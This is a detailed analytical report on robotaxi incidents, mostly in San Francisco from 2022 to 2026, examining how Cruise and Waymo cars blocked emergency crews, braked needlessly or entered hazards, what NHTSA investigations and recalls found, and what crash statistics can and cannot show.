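The 19th Avenue stop is a useful exception because Cruise explained it. The company said the car had come across "an unexpected construction zone" that would have required several lane changes, and that stopping was better. On that account, the car recognised the roadworks, and its planner stopped it instead of steering it around them. City officials replied that the work had started in late 2020 and that dozens of photos of it were online. An out-of-date map may have contributed, and better object recognition probably would not have helped.

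In some of the incidents that look most like perception failures, the cars kept going. On 13 January 2023, a Waymo car drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. Cruise cars entered work zones on 17 May and 5 June and stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of them. After the 17 May incident, the car circled the block and came back twice. Even in these incidents, the software may have detected the cones but misjudged what they meant.

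The city's complaint records are good evidence that robotaxis often blocked important streets, but they show almost nothing about how many of those stops happened because the car misperceived its surroundings.

### What the companies said

Cruise mostly avoided arguing about individual incidents. In its February 2023 reply to the city's protest, as summarised by the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise called the city's arguments improper policy objections and said the commission had no jurisdiction over the effects on traffic and transit. SFMTA had asked for a meeting about the three transit delays, and said Cruise declined to discuss them in detail.

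The commission took the hazards seriously but did not accept the city's counts as grounds for changing its decision, writing that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts." This is a fair statistical objection, given the missing mileage and the uneven reporting. But the city had no access to better data, because the companies kept it confidential and the commission did not require them to report blocked lanes. The commission approved the expansion before collecting that data, which left the city to bear the consequences of the missing evidence.

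The California Public Utilities Commission's record of the August hearing includes figures from both companies. Cruise's 177 retrievals averaged about one every 11,500 miles, and the company said the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles in June. Waymo counted 58 stops in the first half of 2023 under its narrower definition, and said its rate per mile in June was 80 percent lower than earlier in the year. It was confident that its latest software would have avoided most of those stops or got the car moving again without a retrieval.

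These improvements may be real, but they are limited evidence. Friedlander replied that the city had recently had a handful of troubling incidents with the companies, none of which counted as a retrieval or even as an MRC.

### Did the rate fall after 2023?

Nobody seems to have published a city total for 2024 to 2026 that could show whether robotaxis now block streets less. Cruise, which had drawn most of the complaints, left, while Waymo's fleet grew. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) cites data that Fast Company obtained from the city's Traffic Management Center and describes self-driving cars as a drain on public staff and money. That could be true even if each car now stops much less often, because there are many more of them. After the December 2025 power cut, SFCTA staff were still asking state and federal regulators to require more data.

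The argument over who may object has also changed little. When San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion in early 2026, partly over traffic disruption, Waymo (2026) replied that these were general policy concerns and not valid grounds for a protest. It cited the commission's 2023 ruling against San Francisco.

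## What firefighters and ambulance crews reported

Fire crews wrote the most detailed reports in San Francisco's records. They usually gave the time, place and company, often with a licence plate, and described what they were trying to do when a robotaxi got in the way.

From about April 2022, the San Francisco Fire Department told firefighters to file a report whenever a self-driving car seemed dangerous or changed what they would normally have done. Darius Luttropp, the deputy chief of operations, read them all. In a sworn declaration that San Francisco submitted to state regulators, he counted nearly 60 filed by 11 August 2023.

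Other totals cover different periods and companies. Nicholson and colleagues cited about 50 reports on Cruise and Waymo from the start of 2023 to 7 August. The City and County of San Francisco counted more than 43 on Cruise alone by 16 August. Connecticut Public (2023) put the number at 55 for the previous six months, slightly more than the department's figure for the year so far.

The department sorted the incidents into five types. The table gives an example of each from the reports.

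| Type of incident | Example |
|---|---|
| Blocking a crew on its way to an emergency | On 15 June 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a narrow street, and a rescue crew lost about 4 minutes backing out |
| Blocking a fire station | On 7 June 2023 a Waymo car outside Station 2 took over 8 minutes to move while an engine waited to leave for a medical call |
| Entering an emergency scene | On 20 April 2023 a Cruise car crept towards a burning building until firefighters put blocks against its front tyre |
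| Hitting or nearly hitting people or equipment | On 9 May 2023 a Cruise car ran over hoses laid out for a drill and damaged the fittings |
| Driving unpredictably near a scene | On 29 March 2023 a Cruise car stopped in a junction after an incident, then turned into the oncoming lane |

### Three of the reports

Just after 4 a.m. on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was heading along 17th Street to a fire with its lights and siren on. A rubbish lorry had stopped in its lane. The engine's driver would normally have gone round the lorry, but a driverless Cruise car came the other way and stopped alongside the lorry. The engine could not move until the lorry's driver came running back.

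The Cruise car may have recognised the fire engine and stopped to let it pass, as Cruise's siren rule required. If so, the car's perception worked, but it stopped in the only space the engine could use. A human driver who made the same mistake could have reversed out of the way.

The second case happened shortly before midnight on 12 June 2022. Hoses lay across a junction on Anza Street, carrying water to crews at a nearby fire. A driverless car stopped at the hoses, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour while a fire crew and a police officer watched. It caused no damage or injuries. In a note on the report, a senior officer called it "another Cruise mishap".

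Luttropp said this worried him because a car can burst a full hose and cut off the water, and an empty hose can catch in a wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet. A human-driven car had given one of his firefighters a brain injury that way. He wrote that Cruise cars had driven over hoses on "numerous occasions", but the city, in the motion it filed with his declaration, said only that there were at least two incidents.

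The third case occurred on 21 March 2023, after a storm had brought down trees and the overhead wires that power the city's electric buses. Firefighters had the wires on Clay Street switched off, then closed the block with caution tape and warning boards. Two driverless Cruise cars drove through the tape and hit a low-hanging wire, which snagged on their rooftop equipment. They continued uphill through a second line of tape until the tension in the wire stopped them. Cruise employees had to take manual control and back the cars down the hill to free them.

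The officer who wrote the report noted that the cars had not recognised the closed road, the wire in front of them, or that they had hit the wire and were dragging it. If the wire had still been live, the cars could have put the crew in much more danger.

### Why some cars stopped and others drove in

The Clay Street cars probably did not detect the tape and the wire, or did not treat them as obstacles. Both are thin, so a lidar gets few returns from them and may filter those out as noise. A car that misses a barrier does not stop for it, which leads to an intrusion.

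The cars often seem to have stopped when they detected something without correctly interpreting it. A robotaxi may treat a firefighter in the road as an ordinary pedestrian and a parked fire engine as an obstacle to pass. On 26 April 2023, a Cruise car with three passengers tried to squeeze past two fire vehicles on Fillmore Street. When a firefighter stepped in front of it, it honked and stopped, blocking the one open lane. It had apparently detected the firefighter but had not recognised that a crew was working there and that it should wait or take another route.

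Hand signals are harder still, because the car has to detect a person, recognise a gesture and work out that the person has authority to direct traffic. Earlier that day, an officer on Pine Street waved his arms and walked towards a Cruise car to direct it around a fire engine. The car instead moved forward to within about 6 feet of the back of the engine, where crews handle hoses and ladders.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble. At a fatal explosion and fire in the Sunset District in February 2023, a police officer told a Waymo car to stay and lit a flare in front of it. Mission Local, citing his body camera footage, reported that the car kept inching towards a hose until officers managed to put it into park.

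Cruise maintained that its cars understood people directing traffic, but city staff told the City and County of San Francisco that every day they saw the cars fail to do so. In some of the incidents that troubled staff most, the cars detected the people and barriers and then tried to go round them. Better detection of tape, which would have helped on Clay Street, would not have helped in these cases.

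The clearest signs of misperception in the fire department's reports therefore come from cars that didn't stop when they should have. The needless stops look more like failures to interpret the scene. Interpretation also matters for the braking threshold, because blocking a lane does far more harm when a fire engine needs it. A car that does not recognise an emergency will treat a stop there like a stop on an ordinary street.

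Some cars may also have been waiting for the crews to leave. On 4 May 2023, a driverless car blocked Engine 36 as it tried to leave its station, and drove away only after the engine backed inside again. Five days later, a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was reversing into its station, and left only after the truck went round the block. On 26 May, a Cruise car stopped in a junction and drove off once an engine steered round it. The reports do not include the cars' logs, but a car programmed to stay still near flashing lights would behave like this, even when it was blocking the crew. One crew seems to have guessed this, because when a Waymo car stopped on a freeway for their emergency lights, they switched the lights off so that it would carry on.

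### Getting a stopped car to move

Firefighters can shout at a human driver, but with a robotaxi they had to reach someone at the company, who then had to get the car to act.

On 25 April 2023, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck on Roanoke Street. An officer told the remote operator to move the car into the driveway next to it. The operator said he understood, but the car did not move, and the truck had to back out and take another street. A month later, at a scene on Noe Street, a Waymo representative told a battalion chief that only someone there in person could move the car. While they waited for that person, the car reversed to the end of the block and made a three-point turn by itself.

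Firefighters also had instructions for disabling the cars by hand. On 31 May 2023, a firefighter moved a sensor on the side of a Cruise car named Carnation, which was creeping towards the back of a fire engine. The car's screens displayed a message that Carnation had reported a collision. The car then pulled alongside the engine, waited for a few minutes and drove off. This supports the idea that the cars disabled by traffic cones that summer were responding to contact as if they had crashed.

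The city's letter gives times for two delays to fire crews in 2023. On July 26, a Cruise car drove into an active fire scene and took 30 minutes to leave under remote direction. Two days later, it took 17 minutes to clear another Cruise car from beside a parked fire truck. Cruise had told the city that its internal target for retrieving a car was 10 minutes. City officials replied that even always meeting this target would be "an unqualified failure" for someone trapped by a fire or having a heart attack. Luttropp wrote that a fire in San Francisco can double in size in a minute, and that a one-minute delay can be life-threatening for some patients.

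The companies mainly pointed to the training they had provided. Waymo told the August 2023 hearing that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters and had a dedicated phone line for them. Cruise had made a 19-minute instructional video, and told Mission Local that it had "a great relationship" with the fire department. One fire official agreed that the companies had been good partners, but added that "they do not have a good product".

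Nicholson and colleagues argued that the cars needed better training. They asked for better detection of tape, cones and wires, faster ways to keep cars away from an emergency, and quicker communication with crews. They added that both companies had reviewed sample incidents and blamed errors by their own remote staff.

### The ambulance dispute

On 14 August 2023, a city bus with a human driver hit a 69-year-old man, who later died in hospital. The fire department said in a report that two driverless Cruise cars had blocked the ambulance carrying him, according to a New York Times story listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 563*.

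Cruise disputed this, saying that one of its cars had left promptly and that its video showed the ambulance had enough room to pass the other. City officials later said the delay had not contributed to the man's death.

According to the database's summary, Cruise was not at fault for the death, which follows from the officials' statement. But that statement, as the database describes it, still refers to a delay caused by a robotaxi. Cruise's video could show whether a lane was open, but that would not settle whether the ambulance lost time, because a driver may hesitate to pass a stopped robotaxi that could move at any moment. The case is weak evidence that robotaxis caused a death, and reasonable but contested evidence that they slowed an ambulance.

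### The fire truck collision

Three days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck at Polk and Turk Streets. The car had a green light, but California law requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, pull over to the right, and stop until it has passed. Cruise blamed the late braking on a hidden side street and the truck's unusual path, but the car still failed to yield.

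Firefighters on another truck, Truck 3, had already reported two similar near misses. On 25 April, they were crossing Geary Street on Polk Street with lights and siren on. All the other traffic had stopped, but a Cruise car kept lurching towards the junction. On 11 June, they crossed Leavenworth Street against a red light after the drivers in the left and right lanes had stopped for them. A Cruise car in the centre lane did not slow until it entered the junction, and stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels. The officer thought the car had plenty of time to react.

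Human drivers beside the Cruise cars had recognised the truck both times, so the hidden side street at Polk and Turk was probably only part of the problem. Luttropp had written in his declaration, signed three days before the collision, that the cars "do not seem to hear or respond to our sirens".

A human driver who fails to yield to a fire truck faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence. The City and County of San Francisco said it could not cite a driverless car for this, because a moving-violation ticket counts as a type of arrest and the driver must sign it.

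### How reliable are the reports?

Firefighters are good witnesses to these incidents. They usually wrote their reports soon afterwards, and many reports include a dispatch number that readers could check against other records. Firefighters also know better than bystanders what they would have done if the car had not been there.

The reports are less reliable about why a car moved as it did. In March 2023, a battalion chief passed a Waymo car on Dolores Street and wrote that it then turned sharply and "appeared to accelerate" towards his vehicle. The car may only have been returning to its lane, and he had no way of knowing what its software had detected or planned.

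The bigger weakness is that crews filed a report only when something went wrong, so nobody counted the robotaxis that pulled over properly. The department's busiest engine answers about 9,100 calls a year. Even if that engine's crews had filed all of the nearly 60 reports, they would have filed only about one for every 200 calls over the same 16 months. This figure isn't a failure rate, because crews would not have met a robotaxi on many of those calls. The department also had no matching count for human drivers, who block fire engines too.

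Luttropp believed the reports were an undercount, because crews often had something more urgent to do. A senior officer wrote on a report from 26 April 2023 that many incidents were going unreported and that he was telling battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them. That instruction may account for some of the later rise in reports. It explains August less well, when Cruise incidents in the first 16 days exceeded the total for July, the previous record. Extra driving may explain part of that increase, as with the city's complaint totals.

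The companies' logs could have settled many of these questions, as could a benchmark that repeatedly tested the cars with emergency vehicles. But Cruise told federal regulators that it did not keep data on minimal risk stops for long when no one had to retrieve the car. When the regulators asked for a year of records, Cruise could supply only about six weeks. Evidence of why the cars stopped may therefore no longer exist for many of those that blocked a fire engine and then drove away.

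### The same complaints in 2026

Cruise's closure did not end the problem. In 2026, a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin, Texas.

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews over the previous few months. He wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). San Francisco's firefighters had reported many of the same failures three years earlier.

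Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". He seems right about city fleets, since a single San Francisco engine can go out about 25 times a day.

The letter told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings that the agency would schedule by the end of July. It set no deadline for fixing the problem, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes the end of July as one. The letter also specified no penalties, but Morrison said the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns.

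The letter is broader than San Francisco's reports but much less detailed. It does not name a company, describe an incident or give a count, so readers cannot tell whether the Austin case was part of the pattern or whether one company was responsible for most of it. It also treats detecting an emergency and responding to it as one ability, so it does not show how much of the trouble came from perception.

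Texas had already adopted new rules that will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The licensing requirement could matter most, if the state is willing to withdraw a licence. Plans alone did little in San Francisco, where Cruise had a state-approved plan for dealing with police and updated it at least once a year. City officials told the August 2023 hearing that the gaps that most concerned them were between the companies' plans and what the cars did on the street.

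## What federal investigations and recalls found

NHTSA could ask Cruise for records that San Francisco never got. On 12 December 2022 the agency opened PE22-014, a preliminary evaluation of why Cruise's cars braked hard and became immobilised. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage of a federal defect investigation, and this one lasted 20 months.

NHTSA had received three reports in which a road user came up quickly behind a Cruise car, the car braked hard in response, and the road user ran into the back of it. Two people were injured. All three cars had a safety driver on board. The agency had also learned from Cruise, the press and San Francisco's transport agencies that driverless cars had become immobilised, but it did not know how many. It thought the two problems were probably distinct, but wrote that both turned the cars into "unexpected roadway obstacles".

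The agency set out to assess how often the vehicles braked hard and whether there was a sound safety reason for it. It also examined how often vehicles became immobilised, for how long, and with what consequences. Its published findings only partly answer these questions.

### What the 7,632 braking events show

NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators of self-driving vehicles. In its closing summary of August 2024, NHTSA counted 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software had commanded hard braking. It included any event that crossed thresholds such as a rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the count covers braking for a child running into the road as well as braking for a shadow. Nearly all of the events came from Cruise's own data, although ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous* called them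 "reports of hard braking", which makes them sound like complaints.

NHTSA determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a car's protection, such as a cyclist. That is about one crash for every 760 of the 7,632 hard-braking events, but the ratio doesn't show how dangerous phantom braking was, because NHTSA did not publish the share of events that were needless. Assuming all ten crashes followed needless braking, one needless event in 38 led to a crash if 5 percent of the events were needless, and about one in 690 if 90 percent were.

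It also left out the mileage, the thresholds and the results from the other five operators. Without that information, nobody outside the agency can tell whether 7,632 is a lot or whether Cruise's cars braked hard more often than anyone else's.

Cruise supplied 7,626 events and NHTSA had ten crash reports, but the total without duplicates is 7,632, so only four of the ten crashes seem to have been among the events Cruise supplied. The other six may have fallen outside the period covered, or the cars may have braked too gently to meet the threshold for hard braking. If they braked too gently, a count of hard braking misses some of the braking that contributes to crashes.

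### Why a car brakes for someone behind it

Cruise ended the matter by filing a recall, which formally notifies the government of a safety defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers all 1,194 cars in Cruise's US fleet. Cruise described the defect as unexpected braking in rare cases when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, and listed three circumstances in which it could happen.

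One cause of unnecessary braking was that the software wrongly predicted the path of a road user behind the car. For example, it might brake to make room for a cyclist it predicted would swing out and cut in front, when the cyclist was going to stay behind.

The sensors also became less precise when anything following the car got very close. If a cyclist's measured position jumps half a metre sideways between frames, the cyclist can appear to be steering into the car even when riding straight.

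In the remaining circumstance, the car responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. The road user behind played no part in that response but could still hit the car. This circumstance is the closest to what people usually mean by phantom braking.

Loss of sensor precision is a perception problem, a mispredicted path is a prediction problem, and a wrong response to something ahead could start in perception, prediction or planning. Cruise did not match any of the ten crashes to one of these circumstances, and the form's entry for the cause of the defect is "not reported". The recall is still the clearest official evidence that poor sensing could make a Cruise car brake when it shouldn't, but it doesn't show how often that happened.

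Braking is usually the wrong response to a fast follower. In a rough example, a robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour), and a driver 15 metres behind it is travelling at 15 metres per second. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi keeps its speed, the driver gets about 7 metres closer before slowing to the same speed, which leaves a gap of about 8 metres. If the robotaxi instead brakes to a halt at the same rate as the driver, it stops after about 7 metres. The driver needs 31 metres to stop but has only 22, so they hit the robotaxi at about 11 metres per second (25 miles an hour).

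Cruise had already changed the software when it filed the recall. It made the updates during 2023 and during the pause in its operations that ended in May 2024. That July, NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall based on those updates so that the investigation could close. The agency accepted Cruise's data showing that hard braking had become less common, but neither published the data.

### Did Cruise's cars brake needlessly less often than people do?

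At a February 2024 meeting, Cruise told NHTSA that the rate of unexpected braking in its cars was "very low and much lower than a human driver". Cruise based this on "relevant and available" human-driver datasets. The recall report does not name the datasets or give figures for Cruise's cars or human drivers.

The claim could be true. People look at their phones, notice a queue late and brake hard. But the comparison has to separate needless braking from hard braking that was necessary. Suppose human drivers brake hard once every 100 miles and one in 50 of those stops is needless, while a robotaxi brakes hard once every 500 miles and one in five is needless. The robotaxi brakes hard a fifth as often as the humans but brakes needlessly twice as often, once every 2,500 miles compared with once every 5,000.

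To check Cruise's claim, an outsider would need the number of events and miles for both Cruise's cars and the human drivers, with the same deceleration threshold measured the same way. Someone would then have to judge from video and sensor data whether each stop was needed, ideally without knowing who or what was driving. The human drivers would have to be driving on similar streets, at similar hours and in similar traffic. Cruise would also need to give the rate for each software version, since an average over three years could hide a bad release.

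Even if a robotaxi rarely brakes unexpectedly, each of those stops could be more likely to cause a crash than a human driver's hard stop. When a person brakes hard for a pedestrian, the driver behind can often see the pedestrian too, but a driver behind a robotaxi that brakes for a shadow has no warning until the brake lights come on.

### Why NHTSA and the city disagreed about stopped cars

The August 2024 recall did not cover immobilisation. NHTSA wrote that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how easily others could detect it with its automatic hazard lights on. None of the immobilisations the agency reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

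San Francisco's complaint records describe the same kind of stop as a serious problem. Both accounts can be right because they measure different harms. Hazard lights may keep a driver from hitting a stationary car, but the car can still block a fire engine. For example, a Cruise car blocked a full train at Carl and Cole Streets, but nobody crashed, so a count of crashes would not include that incident.

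When NHTSA opened the investigation, it listed these wider harms, including passengers stranded in unsafe places, drivers swerving into bike lanes or oncoming traffic, and delays to emergency vehicles. The closing summary does not mention the delays or give the frequency or duration of the stops.

It also does not give the number of immobilisations reviewed, which determines how much a finding of zero crashes shows. If investigators reviewed 300 stops and found no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 3,000 stops, the upper limit would be about 1 in 1,000. Cruise's practice of discarding data on stops that did not end in a retrieval would have made a large sample harder to assemble.

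The collision near Shrader and Oak Streets, between two private cars passing a disabled Cruise car, seems to conflict with NHTSA's finding. NHTSA may not have reviewed that stop, or it may not have counted a crash between two other vehicles as a result of the Cruise car's stop. The finding is decent evidence that stopped Cruise cars seldom caused injuries directly, but it provides no evidence about the delays they caused.

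### Are robotaxis hit from behind more often?

The three crashes that prompted PE22-014 were all rear-end collisions. In 2023, Missy Cummings linked such crashes to phantom braking. Her later analysis and the study by Alam and colleagues both found that rear-end collisions made up a large share of self-driving cars' crashes.

But rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of a fleet's crashes even if they happen less often. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes in ten million miles and are hit from behind in 10 of them, or 25 percent. A robotaxi fleet has 16 crashes over the same distance, and its cars are hit from behind in 8 of them. That is 50 percent of its crashes, but slightly fewer rear-end crashes than the human drivers had.

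The published shares don't establish that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than human drivers. Showing that would require rear-end crash rates per mile on comparable streets, with minor bumps counted the same way for both groups. Even a higher rate would not prove that robotaxis brake needlessly, because a robotaxi that stops at every amber light will also get hit by drivers who expected it to go. The most useful comparison would separate cars that had been stationary for several seconds from those that had just braked hard.

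There is better evidence that needless braking can contribute to these crashes. Cruise wrote in its recall only that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. After motorcyclists ran into the back of its cars in 2024, Zoox told NHTSA that its software had sometimes braked harder than necessary. The two companies had a similar problem with different vehicles and software, so it was probably not unique to Cruise.

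Waymo's recalls, by contrast, all concern cars that drove where they should not have or hit things, including chains, gates and utility poles at low speed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six up to June 2026, and two more followed in November. None was for braking too readily. This could mean that Waymo's cars rarely brake unnecessarily, but it could equally mean that blocking a street without hurting anyone doesn't prompt a recall, as the result of PE22-014 suggests.

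### Waymo's cars that kept going

In 2025 and 2026, NHTSA focused much of its attention on robotaxis that did not stop when they should have. In May 2025 the agency acknowledged a Waymo recall under the heading *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (NHTSA, 2025). The table covers the five recalls that followed.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
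| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | A prediction change set off a feature meant to keep cars from blocking others |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Too weak a response to water the car had detected |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances"; no full remedy yet |
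| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to hand signals at intersections | Something hid the officer from the car |

News reports disagreed about the size of the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which drew on the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently for each recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing.

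NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that slowed but did not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Better detection alone would not fix this, because the cars had already detected the hazard. NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing a full remedy and had meanwhile updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service.

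### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's June recall came after its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

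On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the next lane and entered the roadworks. Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said, "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026).

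Where wrong priorities were to blame, the software drove into one danger while trying to avoid another. A car that swerves away from merging traffic into a coned-off lane is too cautious about the traffic and not cautious enough about the cones, so changing its general level of caution would not obviously help. It needs a better estimate of the danger on each side. Along these lines, Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

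Every driverless car had the update by 29 June, but it clearly had not solved the problem. According to Rivers, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and Waymo's fleet had grown, so the rate per mile may have fallen.

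The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". One car had also tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock and had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

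The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car may have collided because it stopped treating the officer's instruction as binding once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing lorry was still there. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

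### Did less caution make the cars pass school buses?

San Francisco spent years asking for robotaxis that did not block buses and fire engines. None of the filings for these recalls describes Waymo lowering a braking threshold to reduce unplanned stops. The filings therefore don't show that companies responded to the city by making their cars less cautious, or that such a change caused the cars to drive into places where they should have stopped. In the school bus recall, however, a rule against blocking other vehicles did go wrong.

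In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how these features led cars to drive on while the stop arm was still out. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus. While it was yielding, the software would determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

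Earlier versions of the software had these features without this problem. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a waiting car as impeding someone.

So a prediction change triggered the failure, which could not have happened without a feature designed to reduce obstruction. In terms of the braking rule, the software gave too much weight to the harm of standing still where the law required it and the harm was almost zero. The filing does not link the feature to the complaints about blocked streets or suggest that Waymo had made its cars less cautious in general. But the failure shows a risk in fixing unplanned stops by telling cars to get out of the way. The instruction depends on the car correctly judging whether it is in the way, and some reasons for stopping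 have to override it. Waymo's fix was to add that override for school buses.

Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fix reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, but schools counted more violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, and that public schools in Atlanta documented six.

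NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025. On 6 November 2026 it replaced this with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

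A majority of incidents after the fix is weak evidence about the rate. The update ended eight weeks after the first known case, and the query opened almost a year after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 86 percent would have come after the fix. If 51 out of 100 did, the rate fell from about six incidents a week to about one. The actual share could be anything above half, and NHTSA may have stopped adding incidents well before November 2026.

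The later incidents may also have had other causes. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. In the earlier investigation, NHTSA used a wider definition that included passing a bus whose stop arm was only beginning to extend. That definition would also cover a car that never recognised the bus as a school bus, and changing the car's priorities would not have fixed that problem. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the fix, so the query may show how many began with a perception failure.

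## What tests, crash statistics and reporting rules measure

The companies' best response to all these cases is their crash record. Waymo's is now strong, but a car can block a street for an hour without affecting the company's crash record.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo driving with human crash rates, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They split crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Their earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo's own estimates through the end of 2025 show 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians,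 according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human drivers in newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

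These comparisons are hard to make fairly because human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while companies have had to report even light scrapes. Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human drivers' total. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead removed minor scrapes from the companies' total. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, even with uncertain cases included. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

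| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| San Francisco only | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

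*The San Francisco interval is a rough calculation from Waymo's 25 crashes there. The rear-end rows cover two-vehicle crashes.*

In the last row, Waymo's cars seem to be hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, or at worst about as often. If they brake needlessly, they don't do it often enough to push their rate of rear-end hits clearly above the human one.

None of this applies to Cruise, which did not publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed. They found 32 driverless Cruise crashes in San Francisco that were or might have been police-reportable. At the human rate of 2.40 per million miles, human drivers would have that many in about 13 million miles. Cruise had driven little more than 3 million miles in the city by August 2023, two months before its suspension. Its crash rate in the city therefore seems to have been several times the human rate, though its heavy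 night-time driving may explain part of the difference.

### How a good crash record can miss a blocked street

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. A robotaxi stopped across a junction for half an hour adds no miles, and it adds no crashes unless someone hits it. Waymo could halve its crash rate in a year when it blocked twice as many junctions, and even a flawless crash study would show only the lower crash rate.

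Some of the harm from a stopped car comes from crashes, often between other vehicles. In the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, federal rules required companies to report incidents their cars contributed to, even if those cars made no contact. But a company may never learn that two drivers collided while squeezing past its car.

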